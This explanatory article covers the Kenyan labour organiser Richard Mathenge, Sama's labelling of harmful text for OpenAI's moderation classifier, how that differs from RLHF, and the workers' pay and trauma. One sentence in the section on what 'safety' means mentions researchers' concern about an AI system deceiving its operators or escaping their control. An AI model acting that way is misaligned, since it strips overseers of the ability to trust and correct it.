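# Richard Mathenge on the hidden labour behind AI safety

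## Who Richard Mathenge is and what he argues

Richard Mathenge is a Kenyan labour organiser and former data worker. In 2021 and 2022 he worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, leading a team in Nairobi that read and labelled sexually explicit and abusive text for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Since 2023 he has argued in interviews, a documentary film and union work that AI depends on people whom the industry underpays, harms and fails to acknowledge, and that AI companies must be held accountable for this treatment.

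A data worker is someone who is paid to label, check, rate or write the data from which AI systems learn. Fairwork (2025), a project at the Oxford Internet Institute that scores employers on their labour standards, includes both remote workers and those in delivery centres. A label is the category a person assigns to a piece of data so that a model can learn to assign it too, such as "pedestrian" for a shape on a road or "child sexual abuse" for a paragraph of text. An outsourcing firm employs data workers and sells their labour to AI and technology companies. A moderation classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to detect harmful text, so that a company can screen a chatbot's outputs or remove such text from its training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it towards the answers they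 prefer.

### From customer service to union work

Mathenge grew up in Nairobi, studied public relations and spent years in customer service. The author's note to his *Data Workers Organizing* (2024), the text published with his film, describes his move into AI as a coincidence. He applied to Sama in 2021, during the pandemic. *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023) reports that Sama first had him work on LiDAR images, which a sensor makes by measuring distances with laser light. He picked out people, vehicles and other objects so that self-driving cars could learn to recognise them. When that project ended, Sama moved him to the OpenAI account.

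There he led a team for nine hours a day, five days a week, reading passages of explicit text and sorting them into categories that included child sexual abuse material, erotic sexual content and illegal content. Kantrowitz presents this as part of RLHF, though sorting passages by category produces the kind of data used to train a moderation classifier. Mathenge knows first-hand what the team read and how its members fared, but his account is weaker evidence of what OpenAI did with the labels.

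In Hendrix's *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* (2023), an interview for the website Tech Policy Press, Mathenge recounted that he began as a supervisor and saw no need to read the text himself, although the directors pressed him to. In the second week of production he noticed that his team had become detached and disturbed. He messaged people late at night to ask what had changed, and eventually began reading the text too, to understand what they were dealing with.

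Mathenge has given two different accounts of how the job ended, though both may be true. He told Hendrix that he had asked management for better counselling, got nowhere, and went to a director's office to warn that the team would act for itself. The directors took this for arrogance, he said, and he lost his contract while his team moved to another project. In *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, a Guardian report from August 2023, he instead links the loss of income to the end of OpenAI's contract with Sama, which came eight months early. Sama offered at least one colleague, Alex Kairu, a new image-labelling job as soon as the OpenAI work stopped, which is consistent with Mathenge's account that his team carried on without him. However, the claim that he lost his job because he complained rests on his own word.

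He then became an organiser, and on 1 May 2023 he helped to found the African Content Moderators Union. A "content moderator" is usually a person who reviews harmful posts on social media, but the union also uses the term for people who label data for AI. Mathenge had wanted data labellers to have that recognition. Harrison Dupré, writing for Futurism, quotes him at the union's founding as complaining that "the workers powering the AI revolution" had been "treated as different and less than moderators". In July he and three other former ChatGPT workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama. In September TIME put him on its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI, alongside OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (Musau, 2023, *Kenya's Richard Mathenge makes Time Magazine's list of 100 most influential people*, Citizen Digital, Kenya). Mathenge called the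 listing a win for all content moderators. He also co-founded Techworker Community Africa, a non-profit in Nairobi.

### Pride in the work, anger at the terms

Mathenge states his view most fully in the short text he wrote for his film. The film is part of the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project led by the sociologist and computer scientist Milagros Miceli in which data workers investigate their own working conditions. Mathenge planned the film with Miceli's team, and one of the team's researchers, Adio Dinika, travelled to Nairobi to help with the interviews. Three former Sama workers appear in it. The film is advocacy, made to inspire workers elsewhere to organise, and is useful here as a record of what Mathenge thinks.

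Mathenge argues that AI depends on data workers, writing that "without us, there is no AI". He writes that many of them are exploited and that their work "is never acknowledged". Billions in profits end up in the Global North, he says, while the workers "are used and dumped". He does not reject the technology, but writes that for AI to be "truly transformative", companies must develop it ethically and treat the workers in its supply chain with dignity. Similarly, in an interview for Wangari's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* (2024), he said that bringing investors to Kenya to create jobs for young people was a good thing, provided that the conditions were fit to work in.

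Mathenge is just as plainly proud of the work. "For me, and for us, we are very proud," he told Kantrowitz about the team's contribution to ChatGPT. He described the job to Hendrix as being "gatekeepers to protect future interactors of ChatGPT". Yet in the same year he told TIME that the human workers behind AI "are being treated as trash". These views are consistent. He could hardly complain that nobody acknowledged the labels if he thought them worthless, and his belief that the work did some good gives his anger much of its force.

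He also openly says that he wanted the job. Kenya's economy was struggling, and he told Kantrowitz that getting work in a developing country was "a blessing in itself". He sees this need for work as limiting workers' freedom. He told Hendrix that outsourcing firms look for young and vulnerable people who will find it hard to question a policy when they need the pay at the end of the month. A defender of Sama could instead take his wanting the job as evidence that the workers chose freely and gained by it.

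His words often appear beside those of colleagues and are easy to confuse with theirs. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on his team, told Kantrowitz that making ChatGPT safe "destroyed my family" and that he was still struggling with trauma. Okinyi is now chief executive of Techworker Community Africa and joined the magazine's list a year after Mathenge, as TIME's *Mophat Okinyi* (2024) records. In the Hendrix interview, Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook moderator, predicted lasting demand for human moderators because no computer could outsmart human intelligence. James Oyange, who had moderated TikTok, said that companies should stop outsourcing the work altogether. Mathenge made neither claim there. He asked Altman and other executives to help make regulation that would also accommodate "the human labor".

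### His position since 2025

Mathenge has kept to this view but widened its target. He spoke mostly about one employer and one client in 2023, and by April 2025 he was pursuing the secrecy of outsourcing in general. *Report reveals big tech's secretive outsourcing practices exploiting African workers* (2025), an extract from the news outlet Rest of World published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes how five members of the union asked companies for the personal data held on them, to trace who passes what to whom. Mathenge sent his request to Teleperformance, a French outsourcing firm where he had worked in customer service. He said that after a month he had received very little, and could not open some of it. Teleperformance replied that within 14 days it had contacted everyone who made a request and advised them how Kenya's data protection law applied.

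In December 2025 Mathenge and seven co-authors published a study of the industry. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou et al., 2025) describes African moderators and labellers as working in precarious conditions "while remaining invisible to users", and its subtitle includes the phrase "a Struggle for Recognition". Because the paper was jointly written, the wording may not be his own, but he put his name to it, and the complaint is recognisably the one from his film.

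In 2026 he joined a panel of participants from *Ghost in the Machine*, Valerie Veatch's documentary on the history of AI, which premiered at the Sundance Film Festival. According to the notes to Sundance Collab's *Tackling the Ethics of AI*, he has fought for better conditions through regulation and done policy work with Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large technology companies. So he now works partly inside the industry's institutions, which fits his 2023 call for executives and workers to make rules together. In *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, published in November, Perrigo (2026) reported from a letter to creditors that Sama was winding down and selling its assets.

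### The argument in four steps

Mathenge has made his case in pieces, to journalists, to parliament and on film, and he has never laid it out in order. The following is a reconstruction from those scattered statements:

1. People made systems such as ChatGPT safer by labelling harmful text.
2. Those people earned little, and the work harmed them.
3. AI firms profit from this work while they hide it or undervalue it.
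4. The firms therefore owe the workers fair pay, protection, recognition and a voice.

Mathenge's description of his team as gatekeepers supports the first step of his argument, and OpenAI agrees with him about the purpose of the work. In a statement to Big Technology Podcast's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Was Traumatizing*, the company said that it had engaged Sama "to create safer AI systems and prevent harmful outputs". The statement doesn't establish how much the team contributed. A Sama spokesperson told Wangari that the firm never completed its pilot project with OpenAI, so the work may have supplied only part of what OpenAI needed.

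The step is also more modest than "without us, there is no AI". That sentence covers all data work, including the street scenes that Mathenge labelled for self-driving cars. The system needed those labels to learn what it had to recognise to work at all, while the labels on explicit text helped to keep certain material away from users. Someone could accept that AI firms needed people for the first task and still doubt how much they needed them for the second, or the reverse.

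On the second step, the parties disagree more about figures than about the nature of the work. Mathenge said his team earned about a dollar an hour, and *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) also reported a figure below two dollars. OpenAI said it had paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Mathenge describes the harm as "serious trauma", while in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* the company acknowledged that the Kenyans had done "challenging work", a much weaker phrase.

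The third step contains two accusations, that the work is undervalued and that it is deliberately hidden, and they need different evidence. Neglect is enough to explain the first, and others make similar points. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* describes the people who label training data as essential and their contributions as "frequently overlooked", and Fairwork writes of "hidden human labour". The second accusation requires evidence of intent, which lies in contracts that restrict what outsourcing firms may say about their clients. This is why the data requests of 2025 matter to Mathenge's case.

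The fourth step of the argument moves from fact to obligation. It relies on a principle Mathenge doesn't spell out, that a company that profits from harmful work has duties to the people who do it, even when another firm employs them. Someone who thinks only the direct employer has such duties can accept all three factual steps and still reject the conclusion. Mathenge's demands also depend on different steps. If the work was harmful and badly paid, the workers' claim to protection and better pay stands whether or not their labels improved ChatGPT, but their claim to recognition depends on how much they contributed.

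### What "safety" means here

Mathenge calls a product "safe" if it does not expose people to harmful content. He told Hendrix that his team's task was to give future users of ChatGPT "a safe space". Many AI researchers use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophes, such as an AI system deceiving the people who run it, escaping their control, or helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Labelling a passage about child abuse helps a company filter such passages, but it does very little to reveal whether a capable system is concealing its aims.

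Journalists have sometimes conflated the two senses. Kantrowitz writes of the harm some people suffer "to align the AI systems with our values", and "align" is the word researchers use when discussing catastrophic risks. Mathenge's argument relies only on the narrower sense. He has claimed that people in Nairobi helped keep abusive sexual text out of a chatbot now used worldwide, and whether that is true depends on what their labels did inside OpenAI's systems.

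## How the labels made ChatGPT safer, and whether safety still depends on them

OpenAI used the labels from Nairobi to build a moderation classifier, a filter for harmful text, following the example of social media companies. GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, had learned from hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and it was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Perrigo explains that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to remove such text from the training data by hand.

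### From a passage to a filter

OpenAI's researchers first chose the text. According to *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a Wall Street Journal podcast based on Karen Hao's reporting, some passages were human writing from the worst parts of the web, and others were generated by AI systems. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages in regular deliveries. Early passages were two sentences at most, but later ones ran to five or six paragraphs. At first the workers did not know that OpenAI was the client.

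Around three dozen workers worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Junior staff read each passage and chose a category, and quality analysts checked their choices. Kantrowitz reports that Mathenge's team could mark a passage as child abuse, erotic, illegal or nonsexual.

Those options closely match a scheme OpenAI published in August 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a moderation classifier with five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. It divides sexual content into material involving minors, acts that could be illegal, erotic content that shows nothing illegal, and non-erotic text such as sex education. The paper does not name the outsourcing firms, so an outsider cannot trace any label to Sama. Still, the match suggests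 that Mathenge's team used this scheme or an early version of it.

Labellers had to use judgement when sorting the text. In March 2022 a Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence when a character's consent became ambiguous partway through. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply. When instructions are vague, labellers rely on their own opinions, and the resulting inconsistency makes the model harder to train. Markov and colleagues therefore held regular sessions to settle borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

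The researchers also audited the labels. Harmful passages are so rare that, in a random sample, a labeller who marked everything as harmless would agree with an auditor nearly all the time. For each category, the auditors therefore drew ten passages that labellers had marked as harmful, to find false alarms, and ten that the model rated as probably harmful, to find misses. The researchers also split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. They audited a share of the passages where model and label disagreed, and if more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, labellers redid all the disputed passages.

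OpenAI then trained a lightweight GPT model on the results. The classifier gives any text eight scores, one for each main category and one each for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* announced it as a free service for developers who build on the company's models. When ChatGPT launched that November, OpenAI (2022) said the chatbot was using the service "to warn or block certain types of unsafe content", and expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content.

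OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's labelling work also helped remove harmful text from training data. The first version of ChatGPT probably gained little from this, because the GPT-3.5 models behind it finished training in early 2022 and Sama delivered its last labels in March of that year. If Mathenge's team protected ChatGPT's first users, it most likely did so through the filter on outputs.

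### How much human labels added

Most of what OpenAI's customers typed was harmless. Only 0.04% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled included self-harm, so labelling passages at random would have wasted nearly all the effort. They used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine what people label next. The researchers selected passages that scored as likely to be harmful, passages with uncertain scores, and some at random. In one test, sexual content made up 1.5% of randomly chosen passages and 25.5% of those chosen by active learning. This made each hour of labelling far more useful but also exposed labellers to far more abuse.

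Another experiment comes closer to measuring how much human labels helped. The researchers trained the classifier on three successively larger datasets and tested each version on text from OpenAI's customers. The smallest set held about 90,000 public examples, some from academic collections and some from web pages that OpenAI's own labellers had categorised. The next added 69,000 synthetic examples built from templates and model-written text. The largest added 60,000 labelled passages from customers. The scores below, on which a perfect classifier would get 1, combine precision (the share of flagged passages that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful passages that are flagged).

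| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic data | Plus labelled customer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

Synthetic data improved the classifier, and for sexual content involving minors it accounted for more than half of the total gain. In the other four categories, the labelled customer text contributed much more than the synthetic data. When the researchers added a set of unchecked synthetic examples twice the size of their labelled set, the classifier got worse.

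The experiment can't isolate the value of human judgement, because its last step added human labels and more realistic text together. It is even weaker evidence of what Sama's work contributed, because the passages the Nairobi team labelled seem to have come from the web and from AI systems. The team's labels may therefore be in the smaller sets and not in the customer text that made the biggest difference.

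The protection was also uneven across languages. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English. Hao told The Wall Street Journal that someone who used ChatGPT in Swahili might see more of the material the workers had tried to filter out. Swahili is the first language of Alex Kairu, who labelled violent text for the filter.

### Why this was not RLHF

ChatGPT depended on both RLHF and the filter, which may be why Kantrowitz treated them as one. OpenAI's statement to Perrigo links the Nairobi labels only to detecting and removing toxic text. Other people did the RLHF work on InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

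For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages. In the first, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second, the model produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores answers.

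A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. For each pair, the reward model's loss is:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^{+}) - r_\theta(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y^{-}$ is the other answer. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives each answer a score $r_\theta$. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer $y^{+}$. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, that probability is about 0.88 and the loss for the pair is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs, which pushes the scores towards the contractors' order.

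In the third stage the chatbot answers new prompts and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the chatbot to raise this quantity:

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how likely the answer is under the model in training, $\pi^{\text{RL}}$, with how likely it is under the model from the first stage, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$. $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty, which stops the chatbot from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The final version of InstructGPT was also trained on some of its original training text so that it wouldn't lose other skills.

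A mild invented example shows how the two processes differ. Suppose a passage reads, "Park in my space again and I'll break your arm." For the classifier, a worker labels it as violence, an analyst agrees, and the labelled passage joins the training set. The classifier learns to score such sentences high for violence and low for graphic violence. Later, a user asks ChatGPT for an angry note to a neighbour, and the chatbot drafts something similar. The classifier scores the draft, and if the score is high enough, the system blocks it or shows a warning. This doesn't change the chatbot, which could write the same draft again.

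In RLHF, a user gives the model the sentence and asks it to make it sound more frightening. The model produces four answers: a nastier threat, a firm but polite note, a refusal and an irrelevant passage about car parks. A contractor ranks the answers, and nobody has to categorise the sentence. The ranking is used to train a reward model, which is then used to change the chatbot's own behaviour.

During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness over harmlessness, so a contractor ranking threats might even have put the nastier one first. They left refusing harmful requests to later work. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. But this form of RLHF still left plenty for a filter to catch, because InstructGPT sometimes wrote sexual or violent content that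 nobody had asked for, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible.

### Did ChatGPT need this labour?

The work almost certainly helped make ChatGPT safer. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's workers contributed to the detection tool it later built into the chatbot, and OpenAI had little reason to invent a connection to a story that embarrassed it. The size of the workers' contribution remains unknown.

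It is harder to show that OpenAI could not have made ChatGPT safe without this labour. Hao said of the filter that "you cannot do that without humans", and OpenAI called classifying harmful material "a necessary step". Markov and colleagues wrote in their acknowledgements that their work would have been impossible without data workers. These statements are good evidence that building the filter required people to label text, but not that it required Sama's workers. Sama pulled out eight months early, and ChatGPT launched anyway. Perrigo could not establish whether OpenAI used other labelling firms on the project. If it did, Sama's team was replaceable, but if it didn't, a few dozen people working for a few months supplied the outside labels for a filter on one of the world's most popular products, which would make their contribution remarkably large.

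A rival method appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at the AI company Anthropic without any human labels for harm. They wrote a short list of principles and had a model use them to criticise and revise its own harmful answers. After training on the revisions, the model produced pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a model judged which answer fitted the principles better. These judgements, known as AI feedback, replaced human rankings for harmlessness in a process otherwise much like RLHF. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm.

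People still did much of the work. Human rankings had trained the starting model to be helpful, and training continued to use human rankings of helpfulness throughout. Many of the harmful prompts came from crowdworkers whose task was to provoke a model into producing harmful text, so some people still had to read that text. The method also came too late for the filter that OpenAI began building in 2021. The claim that safety depends on the labels is therefore sound for that filter, given the methods then available, but too strong for safe chatbots in general.

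### Do today's systems still need it?

Progress since 2022 should make human labelling easier to automate. Bai and colleagues found that more capable models were much better at identifying harm, and they expected models larger than their own 52-billion-parameter one to match reward models trained on human labels. Current systems are far more capable than theirs. Training can also do without human ratings where a computer can check the result, such as whether a program runs. Some researchers now expect simulated software environments, in which a model learns by completing tasks, to replace human feedback in some settings, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

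Yet AI companies are buying more human judgement than before. The same article reports that Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data and evaluate models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. As a hedge, Mercor also announced in July that it was buying a start-up that designs simulated environments.

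Much of this labour looks very different from Mathenge's. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, follows a former journalist it calls Katya. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Financial analyses and advertisements can't be tested automatically the way computer programs can, so the companies pay professionals to write the criteria for judging them. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for lawyers to do such work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Like the workers at Sama, Katya was not told what her project was for, and her managers called the customer only "the client".

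This boom supports the broad claim that AI still depends on human labour. It is weak evidence that safety depends on it, because most of the documented work teaches models to do a job well. For example, a lawyer who writes criteria for a good contract makes a model more capable but does not help keep abusive text away from its users.

The recent evidence on labour closer to Mathenge's is journalism without figures. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) describes Kenyan workers as still providing the underpaid labour behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots. *Facebook und Tiktok* (Infosperber, November 2026) reported that moderators had spent years viewing the worst of social media to train AI, without being told that this was the purpose. If that is right, some companies get their harmful-content labels as a by-product of ordinary moderation, and the moderators who supply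 them may be missing from counts of AI workers.

A small number of people could still have to read harmful text for a long time, even if AI feedback has taken over most of the sorting that Mathenge's team did by hand. Researchers who build chatbots told Hao in 2023 that filters need constant updating because users keep finding new kinds of abuse. A capable model can apply a written rule to a new case, but somebody has to notice when the rule no longer fits and check whether the model has applied it properly.

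## What the workers were paid and what the work did to them

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work on the labels, and most of the people who did the labelling probably took home less than $1.50 of it. Mathenge, Sama and the journalists who investigated give different figures:

| Amount per hour | Who gives the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $1, sometimes less | Mathenge, to Kantrowitz | His own and his colleagues' earnings |
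| $1.32 to $1.44 | Perrigo | Junior labellers, after tax, with bonuses |
| Up to $2 | Perrigo | Quality analysts who met every target, after tax |
| $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama, to Perrigo | Workers on the project, after tax |
| $12.50 | Contracts that Perrigo reports | OpenAI's payment to Sama |

Perrigo's figures have the best support, because he saw payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the workers. Agents, the junior labellers who made up most of the three teams, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. Sama added a bonus of about $70 a month because the material was explicit, and paid commission for speed and accuracy. For an agent working 20 nine-hour shifts a month, the basic salary comes to 94 cents an hour, and the bonus raises it to $1.33. Mathenge's figure of about a dollar therefore probably leaves out the bonus, but the difference is not large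 enough to undermine his complaint.

Sama's lowest pay figure is two cents higher than the most Perrigo says an agent could earn, so they disagree even about what the most junior staff were paid. The top of Sama's range is hard to interpret because its spokesperson would not say which jobs paid that much.

We can't work out Sama's profit from the $12.50 fee either. The company said the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Even if every agent had an analyst checking their work full-time, the two would together take home $3.44 an hour at the highest rates Perrigo found. That leaves about $9 for tax, benefits, team leaders, premises and profit, and only Sama's accounts could show how it was divided.

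### How much they had to read

Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. If OpenAI paid for all nine hours, it paid $112.50 per shift, while an agent on $1.32 an hour earned $11.88. The payment for each passage then depends on whose count is right:

| Passages per shift | OpenAI's payment to Sama, per passage | Agent's pay, per passage | Time for each passage |
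|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | $1.61 | $0.17 | 7.7 minutes |
| 150 | $0.75 | $0.08 | 3.6 minutes |
| 250 | $0.45 | $0.05 | 2.2 minutes |

The two sides may be describing different stages of the project. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000 and grew longer over time. A person could get through 250 short passages in a nine-hour shift, but 250 long ones would total a quarter of a million words, too many to read in that time.

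The size of the contracts offers another rough check. OpenAI said they were worth about $150,000 in the end, enough for 12,000 hours at the agreed rate. In that time, workers would have labelled about 93,000 passages at Sama's pace and 333,000 at the fastest pace the workers described. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent tens of thousands, so Sama's figure fits better as an average. However, the workers were describing what managers expected of them, and several people may have labelled the same passage. The $150,000 would also cover only 37 shifts for each of three dozen workers, although the project lasted for months. OpenAI may therefore have paid for fewer hours than people spent at their desks, which would make its real payment per passage lower than the table suggests.

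### Compared with other jobs in Nairobi

Kenya has no universal minimum wage. According to Perrigo, the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52 an hour. That is more than an agent could earn on the project but less than a successful quality analyst could. Sama told The Wall Street Journal that it set pay by a recognised formula for a living wage.

Sama looks much more generous in a study from shortly before the project. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) put average pay for entry-level staff at $301 a month including benefits, about 2.5 times the country's formal minimum wage. The two comparisons differ mainly in their benchmark. That ratio implies a minimum of about $120 a month, whereas a receptionist on the minimum rate of $1.52 an hour would earn about $274 for 180 hours. An agent on the OpenAI project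 earned roughly $240 a month before commission, so Sama could truthfully say that it paid twice a legal minimum, and its critics that it paid somewhat less than the minimum for an ordinary office job in the capital.

### Trauma and counselling

All four workers who spoke to Perrigo said that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read, and called the experience "torture". Alex Kairu told The Wall Street Journal that he had nightmares, became afraid of people and needed his brother's company before he could sleep. Mophat Okinyi, the quality analyst on Mathenge's team, described insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks to Kantrowitz. He had not told his wife what the work involved because he did not want to frighten her. He grew distant from her and his stepdaughter. One evening he came home to find that they had moved out, and his wife told him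 that he was no longer the man she had married.

These reports rely on testimony, and none includes a clinical assessment. The witnesses chose to speak and some were already campaigning, so their accounts cannot show how common the symptoms were across the whole group. The pandemic and money worries may also have contributed. But workers described similar symptoms to different journalists, and Mathenge recalled his team withdrawing in the second week of production, which suggests that the text was a cause.

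Much of the other evidence concerns people who moderated Facebook. A 2024 lawsuit alleged severe post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety among 140 former Sama moderators, according to the Shopifreaks newsletter item *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026). Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that moderators were still pressing Meta, Facebook's owner, over damage to their mental health. Facebook's moderators watched videos and looked at photographs, while Mathenge's team read text for about five months. The moderators' allegations make his claim more plausible, but we can't tell from them how badly the ChatGPT team suffered.

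Sama and the workers also disagree about how much help was available. The four workers told Perrigo that counselling sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said Sama offered only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called this incorrect and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Both accounts could be partly true, since a worker may have a right to counselling but be unable to attend because of an unfinished quota.

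Mathenge and Okinyi also criticised the quality of the sessions. Mathenge told Kantrowitz that the counsellor was "not qualified" and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Okinyi recalled similar small talk after eight hours of reading about abuse. Neither could easily judge a therapist's credentials, and a professional might well open with simple questions, but both found that the sessions did not help.

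A Sama spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the firm's leaders had been unaware of the project's psychological impact, and that workers also had prayer and meditation rooms. The claim that leaders were unaware is hard to reconcile with Mathenge's account of asking management for better counselling, and with the monthly bonus. A company that pays people extra to read explicit material knows the material is unpleasant, even if it underestimates the damage.

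### How the project ended

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal under American law. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them. Sama told Perrigo that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, that it had never wanted images of child abuse and that it had not opened the files. Sama cancelled the pilot and all its other work for OpenAI, including the text labelling.

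Four employees said that managers gave them a different reason. On 14 February TIME had published an investigation into Sama's moderation of Facebook, and three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The dispute over images and the bad publicity may both have contributed. When human resources staff told the labellers that the work was ending, they said that Sama no longer wanted to expose employees to such content. One worker recalled that the team replied, "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

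Sama moved most of the team to projects that did not pay the explicit-content bonus, and others lost their jobs. Losing the bonus alone cut an agent's pay before commission by nearly 30%. Sama had ended the workers' exposure to explicit content, but they bore much of the financial cost. Their protest is also some evidence for Sama's defenders, because the workers knew exactly what the job involved and still wanted to keep it.

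### The case that the jobs helped

Mathenge was glad to find work during the pandemic. Coda Story describes a similar case, that of Mercy, a former data worker for Meta. She earned about a dollar an hour, which was low even by Kenyan standards, but a regular income was still an improvement for her.

Atkin and colleagues provide much stronger evidence from a trial that randomly divided 1,115 young applicants in Nairobi into three groups. In the first, 286 people took a ten-day course in digital work. In the second, 548 took the course and could then apply for jobs at Sama. The remaining 281 formed a control group and got neither. About two and a half years later, the group with access to jobs earned 37% more per month than the control group. Its unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower, and its members rated their lives half a step higher on a ten-step scale. Women gained most, earning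 60% more than women in the control group. The course alone produced no clear gain, so the benefit came from the jobs.

Only about half of the people who could apply ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably about twice as large. But much of that gain came from having more work. The group with access to jobs worked 22% more hours than the control group, so its average hourly earnings were only about 12% higher. More hours are a real benefit in a city where 30% of the control group had no job, but the trial is weaker evidence that Sama paid well per hour.

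The trial also ended before the OpenAI project began. The economists describe Sama's work as tagging images, classifying data and similar tasks, and they did not measure trauma. They compared having a chance of a job at Sama with having no such chance, but many people on the OpenAI teams already worked there. Sama had moved Mathenge from labelling street scenes, and another team leader, Bill Mulinya, told The Wall Street Journal that his team had also started with images. For these workers, the trial cannot show whether an extra $70 or so a month, or $3.50 a shift, made up for reading abusive text instead of labelling pictures.

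The gains also depended on Sama's clients. Vota, who once promoted this kind of outsourcing as a way out of poverty, points out in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (2026) that trial participants who had left Sama still earned more than the control group. This suggests the experience was useful elsewhere, although the people who leave may differ from those who stay. But they left one at a time, while Sama was hiring for a large contract. In April 2026 the firm issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. As Vota notes, nobody has measured what happens when so many people with the same skills look for jobs at once.

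### What Sama changed

Fairwork first assessed Sama in 2023 and initially gave it no points out of ten. Sama then made or promised 24 changes, which raised its score to five. By 2025 Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of them, and the score fell to three, even though Sama made or promised 22 more changes during the new assessment.

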